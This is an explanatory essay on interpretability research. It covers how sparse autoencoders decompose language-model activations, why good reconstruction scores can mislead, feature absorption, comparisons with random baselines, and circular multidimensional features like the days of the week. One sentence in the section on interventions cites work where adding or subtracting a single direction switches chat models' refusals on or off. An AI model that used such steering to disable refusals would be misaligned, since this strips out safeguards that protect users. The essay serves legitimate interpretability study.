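# What lists of activation features leave out: multidimensional, nonlinear and cross-layer computation in neural networks

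## Background: activations, features and dictionaries

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained neural network. One of its main tools is the activation dictionary. Researchers run a model over a large body of text, record the vectors of numbers that arise inside it, and fit a long list of directions so that adding a few of them in the right amounts approximates any recorded vector. They then work out what each direction stands for, often by looking at the passages on which it is strongest. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, including directions for the Golden Gate Bridge and for security vulnerabilities in code. The result is a list of labelled directions, and researchers disagree on how far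 it also explains how the model gets from its input to its output.

### Inside a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, a final matrix converts this vector into a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. An activation is the vector the network holds at one layer and one token position while it processes an input.

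Each layer has two parts. One is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the output to the residual stream. A common choice of nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries between the two matrix multiplications are the MLP's neurons.

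Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and every head has two jobs. One is to decide where to look. From the vector x_i at position i the head computes a query, Qx_i, and from the vector at each position j up to and including i it computes a key, Kx_j. The dot product of query and key scores how relevant position j is to position i. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights A_ij that sum to 1, and these weights are the attention pattern. The other job is to decide what to carry. The head computes a value, Vx_j, at each position, averages the values with the weights A_ij, and passes the average through an output matrix O:

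head output at position i = O Σ_j A_ij V x_j

Q, K, V and O are matrices that the model learned in training. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the choice of where to look is separable from the choice of what to carry. With the pattern held fixed, the output is a linear function of the vectors the head reads. The nonlinearity sits in the pattern. (Real models also rescale each vector before a layer reads it, which adds a further nonlinear step.)

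A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have written to the stream. The stream's coordinate axes are also arbitrary, because rotating the whole space and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Finding meaningful units in the stream therefore requires looking for directions rather than inspecting individual coordinates.

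### Features as directions, and superposition

Work on word vectors had suggested years earlier that directions might carry meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if the space had a gender direction. The arithmetic is less reliable than this famous example implies. Lee and colleagues note that, with one popular set of word vectors, it gave the right answer for 75% of analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

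Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned the idea into a general claim about neural networks, the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that dictionary methods rely on, it has two parts:

- The network represents each concept along one direction.
- An activation is a sparse sum of such directions. If the directions are w₁, w₂, … and the concepts are present with strengths f₁, f₂, …, the activation is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, and on any one input nearly all the strengths are zero.

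The strengths can depend on the text in any way, as long as the activation is a linear function of them. One reason to expect this format is that a neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can detect in a single step any concept that has its own direction.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separated the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A multidimensional feature, one that needs two or more dimensions together, would contradict the first claim but could be consistent with the second. Olah thought most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change, but that it would be "back to the drawing board" if features did not add and scale in this way.

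The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features this way, has several counterexamples. The weak version says only that networks represent some features this way. Lee and colleagues object that it can't be refuted, because any counterexample can be dismissed as one of the other features. They want each claim to specify a model, layer, feature and dataset. A network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello shows why. Its board state could be read with linear probes (classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of an activation's values), but researchers first tested for a different feature. Probes trained to predict whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead predicted whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent.

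A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model seems to represent far more concepts than the few thousand dimensions of its activations. The superposition hypothesis is that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) works through an example with five features in a plane, their directions spaced 72° apart. If neighboring features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, reading off feature 1 with a dot product gives 1 + cos 72° ≈ 1.31. The extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2, which the network can tolerate as long as few features are present at once. Interference is much less of a problem in larger spaces, because the number of directions whose overlaps stay below a fixed tolerance grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

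Elhage and colleagues observed this in tiny networks that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They say it is very unclear what carries over from these toy networks to real ones.

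If superposition holds in a language model, researchers don't know the feature directions in advance. If they did, they could use a classical theory called compressed sensing to recover the feature strengths exactly, provided few features were active and other suitable conditions held. Instead, they must infer the directions and strengths together from recorded activations, a problem known as dictionary learning. Mathematicians have proved that the solution is essentially unique when the strengths are exactly sparse and the combinations of active features are varied enough. Levine points out that features in real networks violate those conditions because they tend to occur together.

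### Sparse autoencoders

The commonest way to learn a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few active features. In the formulation that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, with simplified symbols, it has an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

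Here x is the activation, a vector of n numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix E with m rows, where m is much larger than n, adds a vector b of offsets, and applies a nonlinear function σ such as ReLU. The output f lists m strengths, one for each feature in the dictionary, none of them negative. The decoder matrix D has m columns, d₁ to d_m, and these columns are the dictionary's directions. The decoder adds them up in the amounts f and adds a fixed offset c, which gives the approximation x̂. Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

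L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The second is the total strength multiplied by λ, a coefficient the researcher sets. This penalty pushes most strengths to zero.

In a small example that can be worked out by hand, activations have two dimensions and the dictionary holds three directions of length 1: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The offsets are zero and λ is 0.1.

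The activation x = (1.2, 1.6) equals 2d₃, so one active feature reconstructs it exactly, with a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.20. It also equals 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂, but using those two features gives a higher loss of 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28, so training tends towards the single feature. For x = (2.2, 1.6), the closest reconstruction using d₃ alone is 2.6d₃ = (1.56, 2.08), which has a squared error of 0.64 and a loss of 0.64 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 0.90. Two active features, d₁ at strength 1 and d₃ at strength 2, reconstruct it exactly, with a loss of 0.1 × 3 = 0.30.

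We can't tell from the first activation, (1.2, 1.6), alone whether the network stored one concept at strength 2 or two concepts at strengths 1.2 and 1.6. Both lists reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty.

The encoder has its own limits because it must compute the strengths in one pass. An encoder with rows (1, −0.75), (−1, 0.75) and (0, 1.25), followed by ReLU, finds the correct strengths for both activations above. For the activation (0, 1), which is just d₂, it returns strengths of 0, 0.75 and 1.25, which the decoder turns into (0.75, 1.75). *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses the term "amortization gap" for what an SAE loses by replacing a separate search for each activation with a single pass.

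The penalty also shrinks the strengths. For x = (1.2, 1.6), the loss is lowest when d₃ has strength 1.95 rather than the true 2. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths for each activation. Other SAEs use JumpReLU, which zeroes any strength below a learned threshold and leaves the rest unchanged.

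The method scaled quickly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used it to extract more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer, according to Anthropic's summary. A year later, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. *Gemma Scope* calls the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts the network is supposed to represent. Most of the literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that they are the same.

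### Scores and interventions

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by three numbers. The first, variance explained, is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the average squared error from always guessing the average activation. The second, L0, is the average number of features with nonzero strength per activation. The third is how much the language model's prediction loss rises when researchers replace x with x̂ in the middle of a run and let the remaining layers continue from x̂. Prediction loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

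These scores don't always change together. When He and colleagues compared SAEs with about 80 and about 160 active features on a Qwen3 model, variance explained hardly differed, but the SAEs with more active features generally damaged the model's predictions less. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on the output of a single MLP or attention layer, when unexplained variance was roughly comparable. Their explanation is that every later layer depends on the residual stream, whereas one layer's output is usually a small part of it.

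A dictionary's score also depends on the baseline. Some researchers report how much of the loss a dictionary recovers compared with setting the activation to zero. The GPT-4 dictionary of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2% by that measure, but zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any dictionary would score well. Replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions left GPT-4 predicting text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

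No reconstruction score shows that the network makes use of a particular feature. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a network forms a linear representation from whether later computation uses it, and a probe can settle only the former. Testing for use takes an intervention, a change to an activation during a run to see what the output does. There are three common kinds:

- **Removing** (or ablating) takes a feature out. For a dictionary feature with strength f_i and direction d_i, one subtracts f_i d_i from the activation.
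- **Patching** overwrites an activation with one saved from a run on a different input, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it. Suppose one copies an activation from "The keys on the table" into a run on "The key on the table". If the model now prefers "are" to "is", the copied vector carried the grammatical number.
- **Steering** adds a chosen direction, scaled up or down, to push behaviour one way. Levine cites work on several chat models in which adding or subtracting a single direction switches refusals on or off.

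Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders are related to SAEs but model the network's computation more directly. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features approximate what the layer does to an activation, whereas an SAE's features describe the activation itself. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

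These methods all produce a list of directions and strengths. Levine asks whether an SAE recovers features the network uses or imposes a new coordinate system that only makes activations easier to describe. Even a list of the right features might leave out how the network combines them or how it routes them, which raises the question of when such a list explains what the network does.

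## What a good reconstruction score leaves open

When researchers offer a dictionary as an explanation of a model, they usually rely on an inference like this one:

1. The dictionary rebuilds the network's activations with little error.
2. People can tell what its features stand for.
3. Therefore the list of features names the quantities the network computes with.

Variance explained and prediction loss are evidence for the first premise. For the second, researchers often use automated interpretability, in which one language model describes a feature from sample passages and another uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. The conclusion goes beyond both premises because it is about what later layers do with the activation.

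If x̂ equals x exactly, replacing x with x̂ leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, because every later layer receives the same input. This holds however one splits x into parts. The activation's raw coordinates reconstruct it with no error, but few people would accept a list of coordinates as an explanation. A dictionary with a separate direction for every activation in the dataset would also be exact, and as sparse as possible, but it would explain nothing.

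Asking for interpretable features rules out many such lists. But a feature can have an obvious meaning and play no part in later computation, or play a part without having an obvious meaning. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of a loop counter. A network could depend on the counter even though it matches nothing in the input or output, which would make it very hard to label from passages of text. According to the essay, a large enough catalogue of features completely describes a model only if nearly every variable the network uses has its own direction and every direction has a single human-readable meaning. Its author doubts both assumptions but still thinks SAEs are worth working on.

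The conclusion can therefore be false even if the premises are true. Because the score is an average, it may hide something rare or small. The remaining error may also matter, or the dictionary may reconstruct the activation from the wrong features.

### What averages hide

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that some mechanism in a model is active on one token in a million and that the dictionary misses it completely. On ordinary tokens the dictionary leaves 10% of the variance unexplained. On the rare token it leaves all of it. If the activations are otherwise of similar size, the average unexplained share over a million tokens is

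(999,999 × 0.1 + 1 × 1) / 1,000,000 = 0.1000009

Variance explained falls from 90% to 89.99991%, and prediction loss barely changes either. If the model gives the right next token a probability of 0.99 when the mechanism works and 0.0001 when the reconstruction has removed it, the loss on that token rises by ln(0.99/0.0001) ≈ 9.2. The case occurs once in a million tokens, so the average loss rises by only 0.0000092 per token. A test set of 100,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of not including the case, but a service that processes a billion tokens a day would encounter it about a thousand times daily.

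Training favours common features for the same reason. If we ignore the sparsity penalty and assume that a missing feature's direction is perpendicular to those already in the dictionary, adding the feature lowers the average squared error by its frequency times its mean squared strength. A feature that is 1,000 times as common as another therefore lowers the error by the same amount at about a thirtieth of the strength, so a dictionary with limited room will tend to include the common one.

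This happens in practice. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Anthropic's largest dictionary for the model, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a chemical element, city, animal or food had its own feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training data. If that pattern holds, a dictionary would need roughly a billion working features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

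A dictionary can lack a feature for something and still contain the information. One feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The Google DeepMind researcher's essay raises a different possibility, which adding more features might not address. A chess-playing network might know how knights move only in the sense that many separate heuristics produce legal knight moves, with no feature for the rule anywhere. When researchers already know which behaviour they are worried about, they can also test a dictionary on text chosen to trigger it, instead of on a random sample.

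Averaging over directions can mislead as badly as averaging over tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the overall score into two parts, one for the direction along which activations vary most and one for everything else:

unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along that direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share of the rest)

Here w is the fraction of the total variance that lies along the dominant direction. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost exactly, so when w is close to 1 the overall score is high even if they reconstruct the rest poorly. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The unexplained fraction was about 890 times larger outside that direction than overall, which implies that the direction held roughly 99.9% of the variance. Across the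 models tested, standard SAEs with 64 active features left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Letting the dominant direction bypass the SAE cut this error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models, so the dominant direction doesn't cause most of it.

Variance is not a good guide to what matters for behaviour either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they estimated how changes to an activation affect the chance of the model producing that token then or later, which gave one direction per token. They then split the vector for a concept into a part built from 16 of these directions, which held 6–7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. In one task, swapping the small part for that of a second concept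 put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The experiment did not test whether SAEs lose the small part, and Shi and colleagues know of no replication. If the result holds up, a dictionary could keep over 90% of such a vector's variance and lose most of what affects the output.

### The error that remains

Dictionaries for language models leave some reconstruction error at every size researchers have tried. If the error were random noise, one could perhaps ignore it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested whether it is in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They mainly used openly released SAEs for layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. On about 247,000 activations, they fitted one linear regression to predict the squared length of the error from the original activation,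 and another to predict the error vector itself from the same input.

Both fits worked surprisingly well. On activations held out from the fitting, R², the regression counterpart of variance explained, was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the squared length of the error and between 0.15 and 0.72 for the error vector. How badly a large SAE did on a given token was also predictable from how badly small ones did. Shi and colleagues caution that the R² for the vector averages over coordinates without weighting them by how much they vary, so it isn't a fraction of the total error, though people sometimes summarise the result as half the error being linearly predictable.

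An error can be predictable for harmless reasons. An SAE that always returned 0.9x would have an error of 0.1x, which a linear function of x would predict perfectly. Features that the dictionary hasn't learned can also produce predictable error. If a missing concept has its own direction, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can estimate how strongly it is present, and so how much of it the reconstruction lacks. A bigger dictionary might learn that concept. Consistent with this, Engels, Smith and Tegmark found that the predictable part of the error was smaller in wider SAEs when the number of active features was held fixed.

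The other part, called nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant. Putting either part into the model raised its prediction loss in proportion to the size of that part, so the nonlinear error was not harmless noise. It also had slightly less structure that an SAE could find. SAEs trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for SAEs trained on the predictable part.

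Nonlinear error doesn't imply that the network stores information nonlinearly. For example, the small SAE from earlier, with three directions in a plane, rebuilds the activations (0, 0), (1.2, 1.6) and (2.2, 1.6) exactly but turns (0, 1) into (0.75, 1.75). Any linear formula that predicts zero error on the first three activations, even one with an offset, predicts zero everywhere, so it can't predict the error on (0, 1). Yet every feature in this example has its own direction, and all the nonlinearity comes from the encoder.

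Engels, Smith and Tegmark also estimated what widening a dictionary could achieve. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the unexplained share of variance with a formula in the number of features, m:

unexplained share ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × m^(−0.317)

The formula gives an error of about 31% for a dictionary with 16,384 features and about 22% for one with 1,048,576, so making the dictionary 64 times larger removes less than a third of the error. Under this formula, no increase in size would bring the error below 18.6%. That limit is extrapolated beyond the dictionaries that were measured, and it applies to one training method. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that any of the error is irreducible for all methods.

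The floor may come from a part of the activation that has no sparse structure. Gao and colleagues, who fitted a similar constant in their work on GPT-4, trained SAEs on random Gaussian data. Error scaled as dictionary size to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for real activations from GPT-2 small. At those rates, a tenfold increase in size cuts the error by about 9% on the random data and about 45% on the real activations. Larger dictionaries would therefore do little to reduce the error from a noise-like component in real activations.

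Later work has partly supported this picture. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The specialised SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. Much of the predictable error therefore seems to come from a general dictionary's limited capacity, and the error that remains after specialising seems harder to capture. But the nonlinear part isn't completely fixed, since Engels, Smith and Tegmark reduced both it and the total error by using SAEs trained on earlier components of the model.

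*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) examines when a dictionary is locally optimal, meaning that no small change would lower its loss. Such a dictionary can still omit a feature if that feature varies widely while the dictionary's own features are off. A stronger sparsity penalty makes such omissions easier. Local optimality can also mix nested concepts. If "labrador" is never active without "dog", a locally optimal dictionary with a "dog" feature must blend some of the labrador direction into it, even if the network keeps the two directions perpendicular. When SAEs trained on web text processed code, their errors violated the theory's conditions for an optimum. An SAE that has settled on one kind of text may therefore omit features that another kind would have forced it to learn.

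Some methods for tracing computation keep the reconstruction error as a separate, unlabelled item so that the explanation matches the model's output exactly. The match then depends partly on this error, which remains unexplained.

### Rebuilding the activation from the wrong parts

A dictionary that reconstructs activations with no error could still be wrong about how the network works. Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq made this argument in *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They distinguish features of the activations, which help explain the statistical structure of the vectors, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. Text is full of regularities, and a vector computed from text will inherit many of them whether or not any later layer uses them. A method that analyses only one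 layer's activations can't identify which of these regularities the model uses.

A sparsity penalty can also create features the network doesn't have. Suppose a network has one direction, w₁, for words that start with S and a perpendicular direction, w₂, for the word "short". The activation is w₁ + w₂ for "short", w₁ for other S words and zero for everything else. A dictionary with the directions w₁ and w₂ needs two active features for "short", with a total strength of 2. A dictionary with the directions w₁ and w₁ + w₂ needs only one, at strength 1 (or 1.41 if the combined direction has to have length 1). Both rebuild every activation exactly, but the penalty favours the second, in which the feature for words that start with S doesn't activate on "short".

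Researchers call this absorption. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin and colleagues derived the effect and then found an example in Gemma 2 2B, where a feature for words that begin with S did not activate on "short". Removing a separate feature for "short" on that word cut the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the incorrect ones, by more than 6. Removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Someone reading the labels would probably have looked for the spelling information in the feature for S words, but it was in the feature for "short". This is one clear case in one dictionary, and the broader measurements cover only the spelling of first letters.

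Bushnaq later described an imaginary model for which no single dictionary would be right. The model represents 1,000 animals in a space of only 50 dimensions, spanned by directions for attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal is a particular combination of these attributes. Some circuits use the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Other circuits use the attribute directions, and one of these circuits might link any furry animal to allergies. The model might also use the same size direction for houses.

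In a version with two attributes, size is the direction (1, 0), furriness is (0, 1), and a bear is (0.8, 0.6). When the text mentions a bear, the activation is (0.8, 0.6). We can describe it as "bear" at strength 1, or as size at 0.8 plus furriness at 0.6. A circuit that takes the activation's dot product with the bear direction gets 1, and one that takes it with the furriness direction gets 0.6. Both readings are correct, and both circuits are part of the model. But we can't add the two descriptions, because the sum would be (1.6, 1.2), twice the real activation.

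Halving all the strengths corrects the sum. The dictionary then lists bear at 0.5, size at 0.4 and furriness at 0.3, and the bear circuit's input of 1 is the sum of 0.5 from the bear feature, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from size and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 from furriness. But none of the listed strengths equals the quantity that a circuit in the model reads.

In the full example, a dictionary of animals makes the fact-lookup circuits easy to follow, but the furriness circuit would have up to 1,000 connections, one for each animal. With a dictionary of attributes, the furriness circuit has one connection and every animal circuit has 50. An SAE would tend to learn the animal dictionary because its penalty is lower for that dictionary. An animal vector of length 1 has a penalty of 1 as a single feature, but about 7 when spread evenly over 50 perpendicular attributes, each with a strength of about 0.14. The list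 would then have no entry for furriness, although the model uses it.

Readers of the post objected that this model has no real concept of an elephant. They argued that if an elephant is only a bundle of attributes, then the attributes are the basic units and a good dictionary should list those. Bushnaq replied that some combinations are special because circuits read those particular combinations, and that a list of basic units would hide this just as a list of raw neurons would. I think the example refutes the assumption that one dictionary must suit every circuit. We don't know how often real models are arranged like this, and Bushnaq only guessed that it is common.

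One response to this argument is to train the dictionary to preserve later computation. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains SAEs by putting their output into the model and penalising any change in its predictions, instead of penalising reconstruction error at one layer. A variant also penalises errors in the activations of all later layers. Shi and colleagues report that at one place in a model, the direction with the highest variance had no function after the first token position. An ordinary SAE used 593 features for that direction, while an SAE trained end to end used 2.

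SAEs trained only to match the model's output were unstable, learning different features when the researchers repeated the training from a different random start. The variant that also matched later activations was stable. Apparently, many different dictionaries can match the output. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that training on downstream effects is a step in the right direction, and see its use as a concession to their argument, because it draws on information that one layer's activations don't contain. They doubt that the current versions go far enough, and Bushnaq would rather start from the circuits in the weights and infer the features from what those circuits read and write.

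A direct comparison suggests that reconstruction error is little help in choosing a dictionary whose features predict behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B on three tasks: simple copying, subject–verb agreement and identifying the recipient in a sentence. It measured how often estimates of the joint effect of several features had the wrong sign. Across 1,800 observations per task, these sign errors had correlations with reconstruction error of −0.11 to −0.01. A measure of how well the features' effects explain behaviour in combination correlated more strongly with the errors, at 0.27 to 0.43.

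Others defend the dictionaries as they are. A model might store "red" and "square" separately while an SAE lists "red square", "red circle" and so on. On this view, the SAE still shows which concepts are present, in terms people understand, and several levels of description can be valid at once. To find the effect of "red", one can add up the effects of all the red shapes. This defense seems right if the aim is to learn what a model represents. It is weaker if the aim is to predict the effect of editing the model, because removing "red square" doesn't remove "red" from circles, and an editor working from the list would have to know which entries belong together. The sum also works only if every red shape is listed, and the list will probably miss rare combinations.

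Chughtai and Bushnaq acknowledge that they haven't proved that dictionaries must fail, and say this is why their title includes "may be". An SAE might find the model's own features in many cases, but they argue that a good reconstruction is no assurance that it has.

### Comparing trained dictionaries with random ones

If good scores came only from finding the right features, a dictionary of random directions should score badly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this, first on artificial data made from known directions. Each data point was a sparse combination of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and the SAEs had 3,200 features, enough for every direction. A direction counted as found if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it, an angle of about 37° or less.

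When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them belonging to the most common features. When all features were equally common, an easier setting, two designs explained 67% of the variance but found just 3 of the 3,200 directions, while a third, TopK, found 99.9%. The researchers could count how many directions each design found only because they had made the data themselves.

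They then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the true features, and compared fully trained SAEs with three partly random versions. One kept its decoder, and therefore its list of directions, fixed at random starting values. Another kept a random encoder. The third could adjust its decoder directions, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of where they had started. Everything else trained normally on real activations. Shi and colleagues summarise the scores as follows:

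| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one attribute of an entity without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The versions with a fixed random encoder or decoder were somewhat worse at preserving the model's predictions. The version with limited adjustment nearly matched the fully trained SAEs and sometimes beat them. With five features instead of one to detect each concept, the partly random versions fell behind by 3–8%.

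These results count against the scores, but the SAEs were only partly random. Their unfrozen parts still learned from the data, so a feature with a meaningless output direction could learn to activate in recognisable contexts and get a good label. The version with limited adjustment could also learn a good deal about directions. A random direction in a large space is almost perpendicular to any given feature, and turning it by the permitted 37° towards that feature raises their cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.6. The editing result also comes from only one layer of Gemma 2 2B. At the other two layers tested, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, trained and partly random SAEs both scored near 0.5, which is weak evidence about either kind.

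In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap et al. (2026) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. SAEs trained on the activations of random transformers got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those from trained models. A random transformer has learned no computation, so the features found in it must come from the statistics of the text and the transformer's architecture. Heap et al. recommend keeping the usual scores as useful but insufficient proxies and routinely adding random baselines.

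Better tests would help, but many of the existing ones are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard collection. Scores on two of them got worse as SAEs trained for longer. On one of those two, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored better than an ideal dictionary for artificial data, which contained true feature directions and returned their exact strengths. The scores for automated interpretability and attribute editing couldn't be checked on artificial data because they need real language. Of everything Chanin measured, plain reconstruction error was the steadiest and best at telling SAEs apart, which may help explain why people still rely on it.

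Trained dictionaries do beat random ones on some more demanding tests. One test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model has to supply "Mary". Makelov and colleagues asked whether editing a few dictionary features could change the model's answer as patching in an activation from a different sentence does. Shi and colleagues report that an SAE with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse at this than a trained one. Another test used a transformer trained on records of chess games. The best SAEs scored 0.85 at recovering the position on the board, against 0.01 for SAEs trained on a random transformer. The trained dictionaries had therefore captured some of what the network had learned, but not all of it, since linear probes on the same network's activations scored 0.98.

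## Multidimensional features: definition, tests and the circles found

Each entry in an activation dictionary is one direction, so no single entry can represent a feature that needs two directions together. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) defined such features and searched for them in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In both, they found the days of the week arranged around a circle in calendar order.

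### What makes a feature irreducible

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that maps each input in some subset to a point in a space of one or more dimensions, and the feature is active on that subset. For example, if a model represents integers as evenly spaced points along a line, and 1% of tokens are integers, that is a one-dimensional feature active 1% of the time.

With two or more dimensions, one could take two unrelated features and call the pair a two-dimensional feature. The definition has to exclude such pairs. It calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

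- The feature is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The feature is a mixture: p(a, b) = w p₁(a, b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), where w is greater than zero, p₁ and p₂ have no points in common, and every point from p₁ has b = 0.

In a mixture, some inputs can be described without the b coordinates, and those inputs never overlap with the rest. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

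Noisy, finite data will rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues also measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing a tells us about b. The minimum is over all rotations and all ways of splitting the coordinates. A value of zero means that some rotation makes the two parts independent.

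The mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²])

In two dimensions, each choice of v and c defines a straight line, and |v·f + c| is proportional to a point's distance from it. The index is the largest share of points that fits in a thin band around a single line. The band extends on each side by a fraction ε of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line. A high value suggests a mixture, because one dimension is nearly enough to describe many of the points.

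### Places, dogs and weekdays

Suppose a model stores a place's latitude along one direction and its longitude along another. The two always occur together, but Engels and colleagues still class the pair as separable because they treat the two as independent. In practice they aren't fully independent. Nearly all the inhabited land at 50° south is in Patagonia, for example, so at that latitude we can guess the longitude quite well. Whether a feature is reducible therefore depends partly on the dataset.

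Dog breed could be a mixture, for example if a model gives each of seven breeds its own coordinate, which is 1 for that breed and 0 for the others (a one-hot code). These coordinates aren't independent, since a 1 in one of them forces zeros elsewhere. But each breed has only one nonzero coordinate, so the code splits into seven one-dimensional features that never occur together. If the breeds are equally common, the labrador coordinate is exactly zero for six-sevenths of the points, which gives a mixture index of 86%.

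The days of the week also have seven values that exclude one another, but suppose a model places them evenly around a circle of radius 1:

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

If the first coordinate is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78. If the coordinates were independent, every first coordinate would occur with every second one, including the pair (1.00, 0.97), which lies well outside the circle. Rotating the axes doesn't remove the dependence. No rotation weakens it more than the one in the table, because three pairs of days share a first coordinate there. With that rotation, if all days are equally likely, the first coordinate still provides 1.95 of the 2.81 bits needed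 to identify the day, so the separability index is 1.95 bits.

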